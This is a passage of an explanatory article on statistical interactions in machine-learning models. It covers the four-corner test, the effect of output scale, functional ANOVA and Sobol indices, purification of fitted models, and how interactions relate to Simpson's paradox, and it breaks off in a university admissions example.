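# Statistical interactions and feature attribution as ways to interpret neural networks, and why additive structure helps

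## What does it mean for two features to interact?

Two features of a model interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. A feature is one input variable, such as a patient's age, a pixel in an image or a word in a film review. Suppose a program rates reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The word "good" should raise the rating and "bad" should lower it, but "not good" should be rated lower than "not bad". The effect of "not" therefore has to depend on the word it is paired with. A program that adds up a fixed score for each word cannot produce this order, because "not" would change both totals by the same amount and leave "not good" above "not bad".

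*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the study of interactions to agricultural field experiments at the Rothamsted station in the 1840s, which varied several treatments at once. In the 1920s, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only factorial experiments, which test every combination of treatments, could reveal interactions. The subject gained new importance with neural networks because they learn interactions from data without anyone specifying them. Understanding a network's outputs therefore requires finding out which interactions it has learned.

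### Additive functions and the formal definition

A trained model is a function. It takes features x₁, x₂, …, xₚ and returns a number f(x₁, …, xₚ), perhaps a predicted house price or the probability of a disease. The function is additive if it is a constant plus a sum of pieces that each read one feature:

f(x₁, …, xₚ) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

An additive model is a sum of pieces that each depend on one feature. These pieces are called main effects, and they may have any shape, so 3x₁ + x₂² is additive although it is not linear. Plotting each main effect separately shows everything the model does, because a given change in x₁ shifts the output by the same amount whatever the other features are.

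An interaction is a joint effect that no such separation can reproduce. The usual formal definition appears in Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. Take a set I of two or more features. The function f contains an interaction among them if and only if there is no way to write f as a sum of functions, one for each feature i in I, where the function for i does not depend on xᵢ. For two features this means that f contains no interaction between x₁ and x₂ exactly when

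f(x) = g(all features except x₁) + h(all features except x₂)

for some g and h. The definition puts no limit on the form of the joint effect. A product is the textbook case, but sin(x₁ + x₂) is an interaction too.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu illustrate the definition with the function x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄). The product gives a pairwise interaction between x₁ and x₂, and the sine gives a three-way interaction among x₂, x₃ and x₄. The number of features in an interaction is its order, so these have orders two and three. Features x₁ and x₃ do not interact, because the function is a sum of one term without x₃ and another without x₁.

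A higher-order interaction can exist only if all the smaller interactions among its features also exist. The three-way interaction in the example therefore implies pairwise interactions between x₂ and x₃, x₂ and x₄, and x₃ and x₄. The converse is false. In x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, every pair interacts, but each term omits one of the three features, so there is no three-way interaction.

An interaction in the function a model has learned may not exist in the world. Friedman and Popescu (2008) point out in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the process it predicts. A statistical interaction also does not imply a physical one, so two drugs can interact statistically without coming into contact in the body.

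### The four-corner test

The definition is awkward to apply directly, since it requires a search over all possible functions. For two features there is a test that needs only arithmetic. Choose two values a and a′ for one feature and two values b and b′ for the other, keep everything else fixed, and compute

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

The first two terms give the effect of changing the first feature from a′ to a when the second feature is b. The last two subtract the effect of the same change when the second feature is b′. The result is zero when the two effects are equal. The table shows the calculation for a sum and a product, with the first feature taking the values 3 and 1 and the second 5 and 2.

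| | 3x₁ + x₂² | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f(3, 5) | 34 | 15 |
| f(1, 5) | 28 | 5 |
| f(3, 2) | 13 | 6 |
| f(1, 2) | 7 | 2 |
| Four-corner difference | 34 − 28 − 13 + 7 = 0 | 15 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 6 |

In the sum, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 adds 6 whether x₂ is 2 or 5. In the product, it adds 4 when x₂ is 2 and 10 when x₂ is 5.

Two features do not interact exactly when this difference is zero for every choice of corners and every setting of the other features. One direction is plain cancellation: a term that leaves out x₁ or x₂ appears twice with each sign. For the other direction, fix reference values a₀ and b₀. If the difference is always zero, then

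f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀)

The first term on the right does not depend on b and the other two do not depend on a, so f has the split that the definition requires. This assumes that every combination of values is a possible input. Di Cecco (2026) proves a related result in *The Quadrilateral Loss*. If one instead swaps a single feature against all the others together, the corresponding quantity is zero everywhere, for every feature, exactly when the whole function is additive.

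A three-way interaction needs eight corners instead of four, again with alternating signs. For smooth functions, the four-corner difference divided by the rectangle's area approaches the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ as the rectangle shrinks to a point. Friedman and Popescu use this derivative to define interactions between numeric features, and finite differences for categorical ones.

### Dependence on the scale of the output

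The function exp(x₁ + x₂) fails the four-corner test. If each feature moves between 0 and 1, the difference is about 7.39 − 2.72 − 2.72 + 1 = 2.95. The logarithm of the same function is x₁ + x₂, and its difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Taking the logarithm changes the units of the output but leaves the features and the order of the outcomes the same. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a text on regression, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated data points whose outcomes equal the exponential of x₁ + x₂ plus noise. In a regression on the logged outcome, the product term x₁x₂ had a coefficient of −0.018, which was not significantly different from zero. The interaction was significant in the same regression on the raw outcome.

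Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. In their lung cancer example, current smokers without asbestos exposure had 21.7 times the risk of people with neither exposure nor a smoking habit, exposed non-smokers had 10.2 times, and exposed smokers had 43.1 times. If the extra risks added, the last figure would be 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9, and the difference from 43.1 was within sampling error. If the risks multiplied, which is additivity in logarithms, it would be about 221. So the data are compatible with no interaction on the additive scale but show a strong negative interaction on the logarithmic scale. The investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on the number of extra cases, so the additive scale was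 the relevant one, and there was no reason on that scale for a special programme.

Changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. Let p be a baseline risk that one factor raises by d₁ and another by d₂. If the effects add, the joint risk is p + d₁ + d₂. If they multiply, it is (p + d₁)(p + d₂)/p, which is larger by d₁d₂/p. The two results are equal only if d₁ or d₂ is zero, so two factors that both affect the risk must interact on at least one of these scales. Interactions in which an effect reverses direction also remain under any order-preserving change of scale. Berrington de González and Cox cite a type of hormone-replacement therapy that was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67).

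For a classifier, the choice of scale is hard to avoid. A typical two-class network computes an unbounded score and passes it through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to get a probability p. The score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, gives the example of a model whose log-odds are x₁ + x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the probability by 15 percentage points when x₂ is −2 and by 23 points when x₂ is −1. The features don't interact in log-odds but clearly interact in probability, because the curve is steep in the middle and flat where p is near 0 or 1.

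The probability and log-odds scales can disagree even about the sign of an interaction. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) considers an experiment with two treatments, in which the success rate is 0.6 with neither, 0.8 with only the first and 0.3 with only the second. With no interaction, the rate with both would be 0.5 if the effects add in probability, and 8/15, or about 0.533, if they add in log-odds. An observed rate of 0.52 would therefore be a positive interaction in probability and a negative one in log-odds.

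Simonsohn advises choosing the scale according to the question being asked. He calls interactions that come only from the bend in the curve mechanical, and those in which the variables really influence each other conceptual. Suppose a school texts parents about missed homework. To predict how many more students will get an A, one should use probabilities, which take into account that strong students were already getting an A. To learn whether the messages make students more involved, one should set that ceiling aside and use log-odds. This is sensible, but it assumes that the underlying causes add on the log-odds scale. Replacing the logistic curve with the very similar normal curve moves Grossmann's neutral rate to about 0.525, and his three success rates give no reason to prefer either curve.

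A statement that two features interact is incomplete unless it names the scale, as recent work on other models also shows. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* that a standard medical model of time to death or relapse, which is additive in the logarithm of the risk at each moment, has interactions when its output is expressed as a survival probability. Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, proposes learning from the data an increasing transformation under which the contributions of features add up. Berrington de González and Cox had already given the main reason for caution about such transformations, which is that the result can be hard to interpret. A cube root might remove an interaction, but few people can interpret the cube root of an outcome that isn't a volume.

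### How a hidden unit creates an interaction

In a neural network, each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of features, such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and applies a nonlinear activation function to it. The weighted sum is additive, so any interaction has to come from the activation. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if each feature is 0 or 1, the ReLU unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) acts as a logical "and", with an output of 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its four-corner difference is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Later layers carry the joint effect forward, and the final output is a weighted sum, which creates no interactions of its own. Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove from this that features can interact only if they feed, directly or through earlier layers, into at least one common hidden unit.

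Two features that feed the same hidden unit usually interact, but not always, because units can cancel. With z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the difference max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) equals z, which is additive, although both units mix the features. Such exact cancellation is very unlikely in a trained network. Dense networks pose a larger problem because every feature feeds every first-layer unit, so the connections don't rule out any interaction or indicate which ones are appreciable.

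The derivative version of the test also fails for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with creases where the pieces meet, so its mixed derivative is zero almost everywhere even when its features interact strongly. The four-corner difference still works, as Di Cecco notes, if the corners are far enough apart to fall on both sides of a crease. In the unit above, corners at 2 and 3 for both features give 5 − 4 − 4 + 3 = 0, while corners at 0 and 1 give 1.

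### Which features mattered, and which act together

Much of the work on interpreting networks focuses on attribution rather than interactions. Attribution methods score each feature by how much it contributed to an output. For images, the scores are often shown as a saliency map, a picture of which pixels mattered. Tsang, Enouen and Liu observe that the most popular of these methods score features only one at a time. For the review that contains "not good", such a method may correctly show that both words mattered but not that they mattered as a pair.

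Newer methods score groups of features, but *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that the strength and sign of an interaction do not determine its type. For example, a negative score may mean that two features substitute for each other, or that one switches the other off.

In *Building Bayesian Neural Networks with Blocks*, Zhou, Xiong and Singh (2018) distinguished statistical interactions from the relevance and attribution scores common in computer vision, and argued that people who overlook interactions can misjudge what each feature does. They objected that an ordinary neural network lets all features interact and offers no control over the result. They proposed instead to build the network as a sum of smaller networks, with a penalty that encourages each to use only a few features. After training, they would use functional ANOVA to split the learned function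 into a constant, main effects and interactions.

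## How does ANOVA separate main effects from interactions?

Functional ANOVA separates main effects from interactions by taking averages and subtracting them. Statisticians first applied ANOVA (analysis of variance) to tables of experimental results. *Sobol' Indices* (Owen, 2016) introduces the method with invented potato yields, modelled on a 1923 experiment by Fisher and Mackenzie.

| | Variety 1 | Variety 2 | Variety 3 | Variety 4 | Fertiliser effect |
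|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser 1 | 109.0 | 110.9 | 94.2 | 125.9 | −13.0 |
| Fertiliser 2 | 104.9 | 113.4 | 110.1 | 138.0 | −6.4 |
| Fertiliser 3 | 151.8 | 160.9 | 111.9 | 145.0 | +19.4 |
| Variety effect | −1.1 | +5.4 | −17.6 | +13.3 | |

The mean of all twelve yields is 123.0. The mean for fertiliser 3 is 142.4, so its main effect is +19.4, and the mean for variety 3 is 105.4, so its main effect is −17.6. If the two effects added, variety 3 with fertiliser 3 would yield 123.0 + 19.4 − 17.6 = 124.8. The yield in the table is 111.9, and the difference of −12.9 is the interaction in that cell. Every cell has an interaction calculated this way, and the interactions in each row and column sum to zero.

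### From tables to functions

A trained model is like a table with one cell for every possible input. Averaging over the cells requires knowing how often each input occurs, so functional ANOVA needs a probability distribution for the features as well as a function. The procedure is simplest when the features are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others.

1. Average the output over all features. This gives the constant, f₀.
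2. Fix the value of one feature xᵢ, average over all the others and subtract f₀. Doing this for every value of xᵢ gives its main effect, fᵢ(xᵢ).
3. Fix the values of two features, average over the rest, and subtract f₀ and both main effects. This gives the pairwise interaction fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).
4. Continue with sets of three features, four features and so on, each time subtracting every term that uses only some of the features in the set.

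For any set u of features, the general formula is

fᵤ(xᵤ) = E[f(x) | xᵤ] − Σ fᵥ(xᵥ)

where E[f(x) | xᵤ] is the average output with the features in u fixed, and the sum runs over all smaller sets v contained in u, including the empty set, whose term is f₀. The terms add up to f exactly, because the last one is whatever remains of f after all the others. A function of p features has 2ᵖ terms, so ten features already give 1,024, although many of the terms may be zero.

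One can also write each term using only averages of f, with alternating signs, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) do in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. For two features the result is

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[f | x₁, x₂] − E[f | x₁] − E[f | x₂] + f₀

This has the same pattern as the four-corner difference. If f has only these two features, the interaction term at a point is the average four-corner difference between that point and a second point drawn at random. So functional ANOVA detects the same interactions as the four-corner test, and also gives each one a definite shape and size.

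Owen credits the decomposition to Wassily Hoeffding, who broke a function into pieces in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), a study of statistics computed from independent observations. Ilya Sobol′ obtained the same decomposition in 1969 by writing a function as a sum of simple building blocks and then grouping the blocks that involved the same features. Later work by Charles Stone and by Giles Hooker extended the method to dependent features, and Hooker applied it to machine learning in 2007.

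### The conditions that fix each term

ANOVA requires every term except the constant to average to zero over each of its features, whatever the values of the others. A main effect's positive and negative values therefore cancel. A pairwise interaction averages to zero over x₁ at every value of x₂, and over x₂ at every value of x₁, so it contains nothing that a main effect could express.

*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) defines the decomposition by these zero averages and derives the procedure from them. If f = f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂, averaging both sides over x₂ removes f₂ and f₁₂ and leaves f₀ + f₁(x₁). The main effect of x₁ must then be the average of f over x₂ minus the constant f₀. The same reasoning determines every other term, so only one decomposition meets the conditions.

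The zero averages also make the terms orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. Two different terms use different sets of features, so at least one feature appears in only one of them. Averaging over that feature first turns the term containing it into zero, so the product also averages to zero.

### Shares of the variance

The variance of f is the average of (f − f₀)². Multiplying out the square gives the square of each term and the products of different terms, and the products average to zero. The variances therefore add:

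Var(f) = Σ Var(fᵤ)

Dividing each variance on the right by Var(f) gives the Sobol indices, the shares of the variance that come from each main effect and each interaction. They are never negative and sum to 1. When the shares of the main effects alone sum to 1, the function is additive.

Sobol′ gives the example of a product of eight factors, one for each feature. Two factors range from 0 to 2, which makes their features the most important, while the other six range only from 0.75 to 1.25. The main effects of the two important features each account for 32.9% of the variance, and the interaction between them accounts for 11.0%. The other main effects account for 2.1% each. A feature's total index is the sum of the shares of every term that involves it. The total index of each important feature is about 50%, so a ranking based on main effects alone would miss a third of its influence.

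The shares also measure the error from ignoring interactions. Sobol′ proves that if an approximation keeps only the terms up to a given order, its mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance, equals the combined share of the omitted terms. In the example with eight factors, the main effects together account for 78% of the variance, so keeping only them would leave an error of 22%.

Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proposed estimating these quantities by random sampling, which does not require a formula for f. Several variants now exist. To estimate a total index, one draws a random input, replaces the value of one feature with a new random value and records how much the output changes. Half of the average squared change is the variance of all terms that involve the feature. Owen's corresponding formula for a pair of features uses the four-corner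 difference between two random inputs. A quarter of the average squared difference is the variance of the pair's interaction plus that of every higher-order interaction containing both features.

These estimates can show that a function is almost additive even when its formula doesn't look additive. Owen's example is 1/(1 + Σ xⱼ/j!), a function of 500 features. Its ANOVA decomposition has 2⁵⁰⁰ terms, far too many to compute, but the sum of the 500 total indices came to about 1.005. That sum counts each main effect once and each interaction once for every feature in it. The excess over 1 is therefore an upper limit on the interactions' combined share of the variance, which is well below 1% even after allowing for sampling error.

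### The product x₁x₂ on different ranges

Even for the product x₁x₂, most of the variance can come from main effects. Let both features be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that each has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The steps give:

- constant: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
- main effect of x₁: x₁/2 − 1/4 = (x₁ − 1/2)/2
- main effect of x₂: (x₂ − 1/2)/2
- interaction: x₁x₂ − x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1/4 = (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

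Each main effect has variance 1/4 × 1/12 = 1/48, and the interaction has variance 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. The total variance is 7/144, and the interaction accounts for one seventh of it.

Now suppose both features are uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. The average of x₁x₂ over x₂ is zero for every x₁, and its average over x₁ is zero for every x₂. The constant and both main effects are therefore zero, so the interaction accounts for all of the variance. The table also includes a third range.

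| Range of both features | Variance of each main effect | Variance of the interaction | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 to 1/2 | 0 | 1/144 | 100% |
| 0 to 1 | 1/48 | 1/144 | 14.3% |
| 1 to 2 | 3/16 | 1/144 | 1.8% |

Raising x₁ by one unit changes the product x₁x₂ by x₂. If x₂ lies between 1 and 2, the product always increases, and a main effect captures most of the change. If x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, the product decreases as often as it increases, and the average effect is zero.

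The size of an interaction therefore depends on both the function and the distribution of its features. If a hospital applies a model to patients of a different age range from those in the training data, the shares of variance can change even though the model has not. The product fails the four-corner test on all three ranges, so it has an interaction on each of them, whatever the interaction's size.

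Relabelling the features doesn't change how the variance is split between the main effects and the interaction. If z₁ = x₁ − 1/2 and z₂ = x₂ − 1/2, the product x₁x₂ becomes (z₁ + 1/2)(z₂ + 1/2). The new features have mean zero, but multiplying out the brackets gives the same main effects as before. The split changes only if the same function is applied to data with a different distribution.

This dependence is a problem when it is unclear which distribution to use. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) notes that analysts in environmental and climate science often cannot choose a single distribution, and examines how having several plausible ones affects the decomposition.

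### Why interaction terms are not unique without conditions

Suppose someone fits the model f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) without requiring any averages to be zero, then plots each part. Adding any function of x₁ to f₁ and subtracting it from f₁₂ changes the plots but not the predictions, so the predictions give no reason to prefer one set of plots over another.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that the problem affects even the ordinary regression formula a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂. For any numbers α and β, it equals

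(a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)x₁ + (c + dα)x₂ + d(x₁ − α)(x₂ − β)

The main effects in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ depend on the values α and β from which x₁ and x₂ are measured. With α = β = −1, the function becomes (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has an interaction but no main effects. The coefficient of x₁ is the slope in x₁ only when x₂ is zero, which may be an arbitrary or impossible value, such as a blood pressure of zero. For independent features, functional ANOVA sets α and β to the means of x₁ and x₂. If both features are standard normal, the two main effects and the interaction each account for a third of the variance.

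Contradictions can be starker with binary features. Lengerich and colleagues write the same function in four ways, where the function equals 0.25 when two binary features differ and −0.25 when they are equal.

| Form of the interaction | Constant | Apparent effect of raising either feature from 0 to 1 | Interaction table |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | +0.5 | −1 if both features are 1, otherwise 0 |
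| OR | −0.75 | −0.5 | 1 if at least one feature is 1, otherwise 0 |
| XOR | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 if the features differ, otherwise 0 |
| Centred XOR | 0 | 0 | 0.25 if the features differ, otherwise −0.25 |

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. All four versions make identical predictions, but someone who reads only the main effects would conclude from the first that each feature raises the output and from the second that each lowers it. If the four combinations of input values are equally likely, only the last version meets the conditions of functional ANOVA.

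The same conditions reveal what AND and OR have in common. Let X be the centred XOR in the last row of the table. Then

AND = 0.25 + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) − X

OR = 0.75 + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + X

Lengerich and colleagues describe the two interactions as identical, though they have opposite signs. Their shape and size are the same, as are the main effects. The interactions share a shape because their averages must be zero. Every row and column of a two-by-two table must then sum to zero, so one entry determines the other three. Any interaction between two binary features with equally likely combinations is therefore a multiple of the centred XOR.

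This matters when researchers test how well a method finds interactions. In 2016, Wright, Ziegler and König studied whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can detect interactions between genetic variants. They simulated several kinds of joint effect, and their results seemed discouraging. One simulation, labelled "interaction only", used the product of two variants. For binary features this product is AND, which has a third of its variance in the interaction and two thirds in main effects. Another simulation, labelled "synergistic", added a separate effect for each variant. Lengerich and colleagues calculate that the interactions in these two simulations are equally strong, but the main effects are three times as large in the second. They conclude, more hopefully, that random forests find interactions of a given strength more readily when the features involved have large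 main effects.

A unique decomposition can be harder to understand than the rule it describes. "The output is 1 only if both features are 1" is simpler than a constant, two slopes and a negative XOR. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, with the function |x₁|x₂. If both features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, functional ANOVA splits it into a main effect x₂/2 and an interaction (|x₁| − ½)x₂, which account for 75% and 25% of the variance. Someone who sees only plots of these two effects has to add them to recover the original function.

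### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues' purification algorithm converts a fitted model into its functional ANOVA form. It works on models whose output is constant within boxes of feature values, such as sums of decision trees. Each interaction in such a model is a table of numbers, and each cell is weighted by how common its combination of feature values is. The algorithm moves the table's weighted averages into lower-order terms without changing the sum of the terms.

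The AND table shows how this works when all four cells have equal weight.

1. The row for x₁ = 0 contains 0 and 0, and the row for x₁ = 1 contains 0 and 1. Their averages are 0 and 0.5. Subtract each average from its row and add it to the main effect of x₁. The rows become (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5).
2. The columns now have averages −0.25 and 0.25. Subtract these and add them to the main effect of x₂. The rows become (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), and every row and column averages to zero.
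3. The main effect of x₁ is 0 or 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Move that average to the constant, which leaves −0.25 and 0.25.

The result is the decomposition of AND given above. For a model with interactions of several orders, the algorithm starts with the highest order. For example, it moves the averages of a three-way interaction into the pairwise interactions, then moves the averages of the pairwise interactions into the main effects.

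Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass over the rows and columns is enough if all cells have equal weight. One pass is also enough whenever the features are independent. If the features are dependent, removing the column averages disturbs the row averages, so the algorithm has to repeat the steps. Lengerich and colleagues state that each iteration at least halves the amount still to be moved, but this bound fails when the dependence is strong. For example, if two binary features each equal 1 half the time and agree 98% of the time, each step shrinks the remaining averages by only 4%, so the algorithm still converges, but slowly. In simulations with randomly drawn weights, the first iteration moved almost everything.

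Lengerich and colleagues then purified models fitted to real data. One, which they call XGB2, adds up trees at most two splits deep, without favouring main effects over interactions. Another, GA2M, fits main effects first and then fits interactions to the remaining errors. Purification left every model's predictions unchanged, so any change in the plots came from how training had happened to divide the function among its terms.

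The first dataset covered defendants in Broward County, Florida, and their risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending and informs bail decisions. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to predict both actual reoffending and the COMPAS score. Purification changed the main effects of XGB2 considerably and brought them closer to those of the other models. The strength of the main effects also varied with the distribution used for the averages, which matters when auditing such a program for bias.

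In a model of Californian house prices from the 1990 census, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude seemed to show that the most expensive property was in the Pacific Ocean. This pattern came from the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, which the interaction had mixed with the separate effects of latitude and longitude. It disappeared after purification.

In GA2M models of deaths in intensive care, purification did not visibly change the effect of age. But it substantially changed the effect of blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement involved in many interactions, even though GA2M fits main effects first. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification leaves the model as a whole unchanged, so the jaggedness must already have been in the interactions, where it was harder to see. Lengerich and colleagues suspect that tree-based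 models fit too much noise in their interactions, and suggest that smoothing the interactions could improve predictions.

The choice of weights remains a weak point. Lengerich and colleagues compared equal weights, the frequencies in the training data and a mixture of the two, and found that the purified effects sometimes differed dramatically. They argue for using the true distribution of the data, but that distribution is seldom known and is hard to estimate with many features.

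Later methods reduce this difficulty or extend purification to other models. Hu and colleagues run the training data through a fitted interaction, fit an additive model to its outputs and move that additive part to the main effects. This uses only the interaction's outputs, so it does not require a tree structure. Ferrere and colleagues derive an exact decomposition for categorical features, including dependent ones. Computing every term is practical for up to roughly 10,000 combinations of values, and beyond that they focus on low-order terms. They apply the method to a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 black-or-white pixels, and divide each term equally among its features to obtain Shapley values, a widely used form of attribution.

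## Does ignoring interactions cause Simpson's paradox?

In Simpson's paradox, an association in a whole population disappears or reverses in each of its subgroups. A drug might seem useless among all patients, yet be associated with better recovery among both men and women. The statistician Edward Simpson described the paradox in 1951, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had reported similar effects around 1900. Zhou and colleagues give it as an example of what can go wrong when an analyst misses interactions and misjudges a feature's influence.

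The example does not fit the claim well. Simpson's paradox comes from correlation between features and can occur without an interaction. Ignoring an interaction is a separate mistake. The two can occur together, and in one special case ignoring an interaction does produce the paradox.

A feature's marginal effect is how the outcome changes with that feature when the other features are ignored. Its conditional effect is how the outcome changes with that feature when the others are held fixed. In Simpson's paradox, the marginal effect has the opposite direction from all the conditional effects, whereas in an interaction, the conditional effects differ from one another.

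### Simpson's table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's original example of 52 patients.

| | Success if treated | Success if untreated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 4 of 7 (57.1%) | 1.2 |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44.4%) | 2 of 5 (40.0%) | 1.2 |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50.0%) | 6 of 12 (50.0%) | 1.0 |

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. For men, the odds are 8/5 with treatment and 4/3 without, a ratio of 1.2. For women, they are 12/15 and 2/3, again a ratio of 1.2. For all patients together, they are 20/20 and 6/6, so the ratio is 1 and the treatment seems to have no effect.

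Men did better than women in this table, and even untreated men had a higher success rate than treated women. Men also made up 7 of the 12 untreated patients but only 13 of the 40 treated ones. This larger share of men raised the untreated group's success rate by just enough to hide the benefit of the treatment.

There is no interaction on the log-odds scale, because the treatment adds log 1.2, or about 0.18, for both sexes. An additive model therefore reproduces all four success rates exactly. In that model, an untreated woman has odds of 2/3, treatment multiplies the odds by 1.2, and being a man multiplies them by 2. The choice of scale hardly matters here, since the treatment raises the probability of success by 4.40 percentage points for men and 4.44 for women.

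Simpson's paper, *The interpretation of interaction in contingency tables*, argued that the absence of an interaction does not justify pooling the groups, which is almost the opposite of the lesson Zhou and colleagues draw. An analyst who tested for an interaction between treatment and sex, found none and so dropped sex from the model would conclude that the treatment was worthless.

A full reversal can also occur without an interaction. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives an example in which 50% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it. Among men, the rates are 60% with the drug and 70% without it. Among women, they are 20% and 30%. The recovery rate is 10 percentage points lower with the drug in both groups, so the interaction is zero on the probability scale.

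### When a reversal can occur

A short calculation shows what a reversal requires. Let m₁ be the share of men among treated patients and m₀ their share among untreated patients. Let d be the difference that treatment makes to the success rate in each sex, and u the success rate of untreated patients. Then

overall difference = m₁ × d(men) + (1 − m₁) × d(women) + (m₁ − m₀) × (u(men) − u(women))

The first two terms add up to an average of the conditional effects. The last term is the distortion from comparing groups with different proportions of men. In Simpson's table, the average is +4.4 points and the distortion is −4.4 points, so the overall difference is zero.

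If men are equally common among treated and untreated patients, then m₁ = m₀ and the distortion vanishes. The overall difference is then an average of the two conditional effects, so it lies between them and is positive if both are positive. This is a case of a theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Lindley and Novick and to Mittal, that no reversal can occur when the grouping variable is unrelated to the treatment. The theorem holds however strong the interaction is, because the calculation doesn't assume that d is the same for men and women. Randomised trials therefore offer protection against reversals, since assigning treatment by chance makes the treated and untreated groups similar on average.

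Even when features are correlated, a reversal occurs only if the distortion is large enough to outweigh the conditional effects. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, cite a simulation by Pavlides and Perlman in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables with three binary variables had a full reversal. This figure is only a rough guide, because real datasets are not randomly generated and can be divided in many more ways. Distortions that change the size of an effect but not its sign are much more common.

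Combining groups can shrink an odds ratio without reversing the direction of the effect, even when the groups are unrelated to the treatment. Suppose two groups are equally large and half of each receives a treatment. The treatment raises the success rate from 50% to 90% in one group and from 10% to 50% in the other, so the odds ratio is 9 in both. In the combined population, the rate rises from 30% to 70%, which gives an odds ratio of only 5.4, although the increase is 40 percentage points throughout. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2019) distinguishes this mathematical property of a measure from confounding bias, which arises when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. For the same reason, leaving one feature out of a classifier that works in log-odds can shrink the effects of the others,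 even when all the features are independent.

### Effects that cancel

Now suppose the features interact strongly but are uncorrelated. Let y = x₁x₂, as with the product of two centred features in the previous section, but with x₂ equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of x₁. The conditional effects of x₁ are then +1 and −1, which average to zero, so a plot of the average outcome against x₁ would be a flat line. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that x₁ was irrelevant, although changing x₁ changes the outcome in every case. Zhou and colleagues are right to the extent that ignoring the interaction causes this serious error about a feature's influence.

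It is not Simpson's paradox, however, because the conditional effects point in opposite directions, so there is no shared direction for the marginal effect to contradict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction with an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which the effect of an acid poison depends on an alkali poison but there is no paradox. Swallowing the acid usually causes death, but not if one has also swallowed the alkali, which neutralises it.

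Adding x₂ to an additive model does not help. The best fit still gives x₁ a flat curve, because any slope that improved the predictions for x₂ = +1 would worsen them for x₂ = −1. Only a model with an interaction term can represent the two effects.

Some of the disagreement is about how to define Simpson's paradox. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) uses a broader definition that also includes cases where some subgroups follow the overall trend and others oppose it, so an interaction alone can be enough. Zhou and colleagues may mean something similar, because they describe interaction as a "confound" in which uncontrolled features influence the response. But the broader definition combines two problems that have different solutions. Including the other feature in the model addresses correlation, while addressing an interaction requires letting the two features act jointly. Teng and Lin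 also distinguish the two causes, and their algorithm handles them in separate steps.

### Correlation and interaction together

Both problems occur in an example from university admissions. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller proportion of female applicants than male applicants to its graduate programmes, but most departments showed no significant bias against women. Kievit and colleagues use a simplified version with two faculties.

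| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Difference for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty A | 820 of 900 (91.1%) | 680 of 700 (97.1%) | +6.0 points |
| Faculty B | 20 of 100 (20.0%) | 100 of 300 (33.3%) | +13.3 points |
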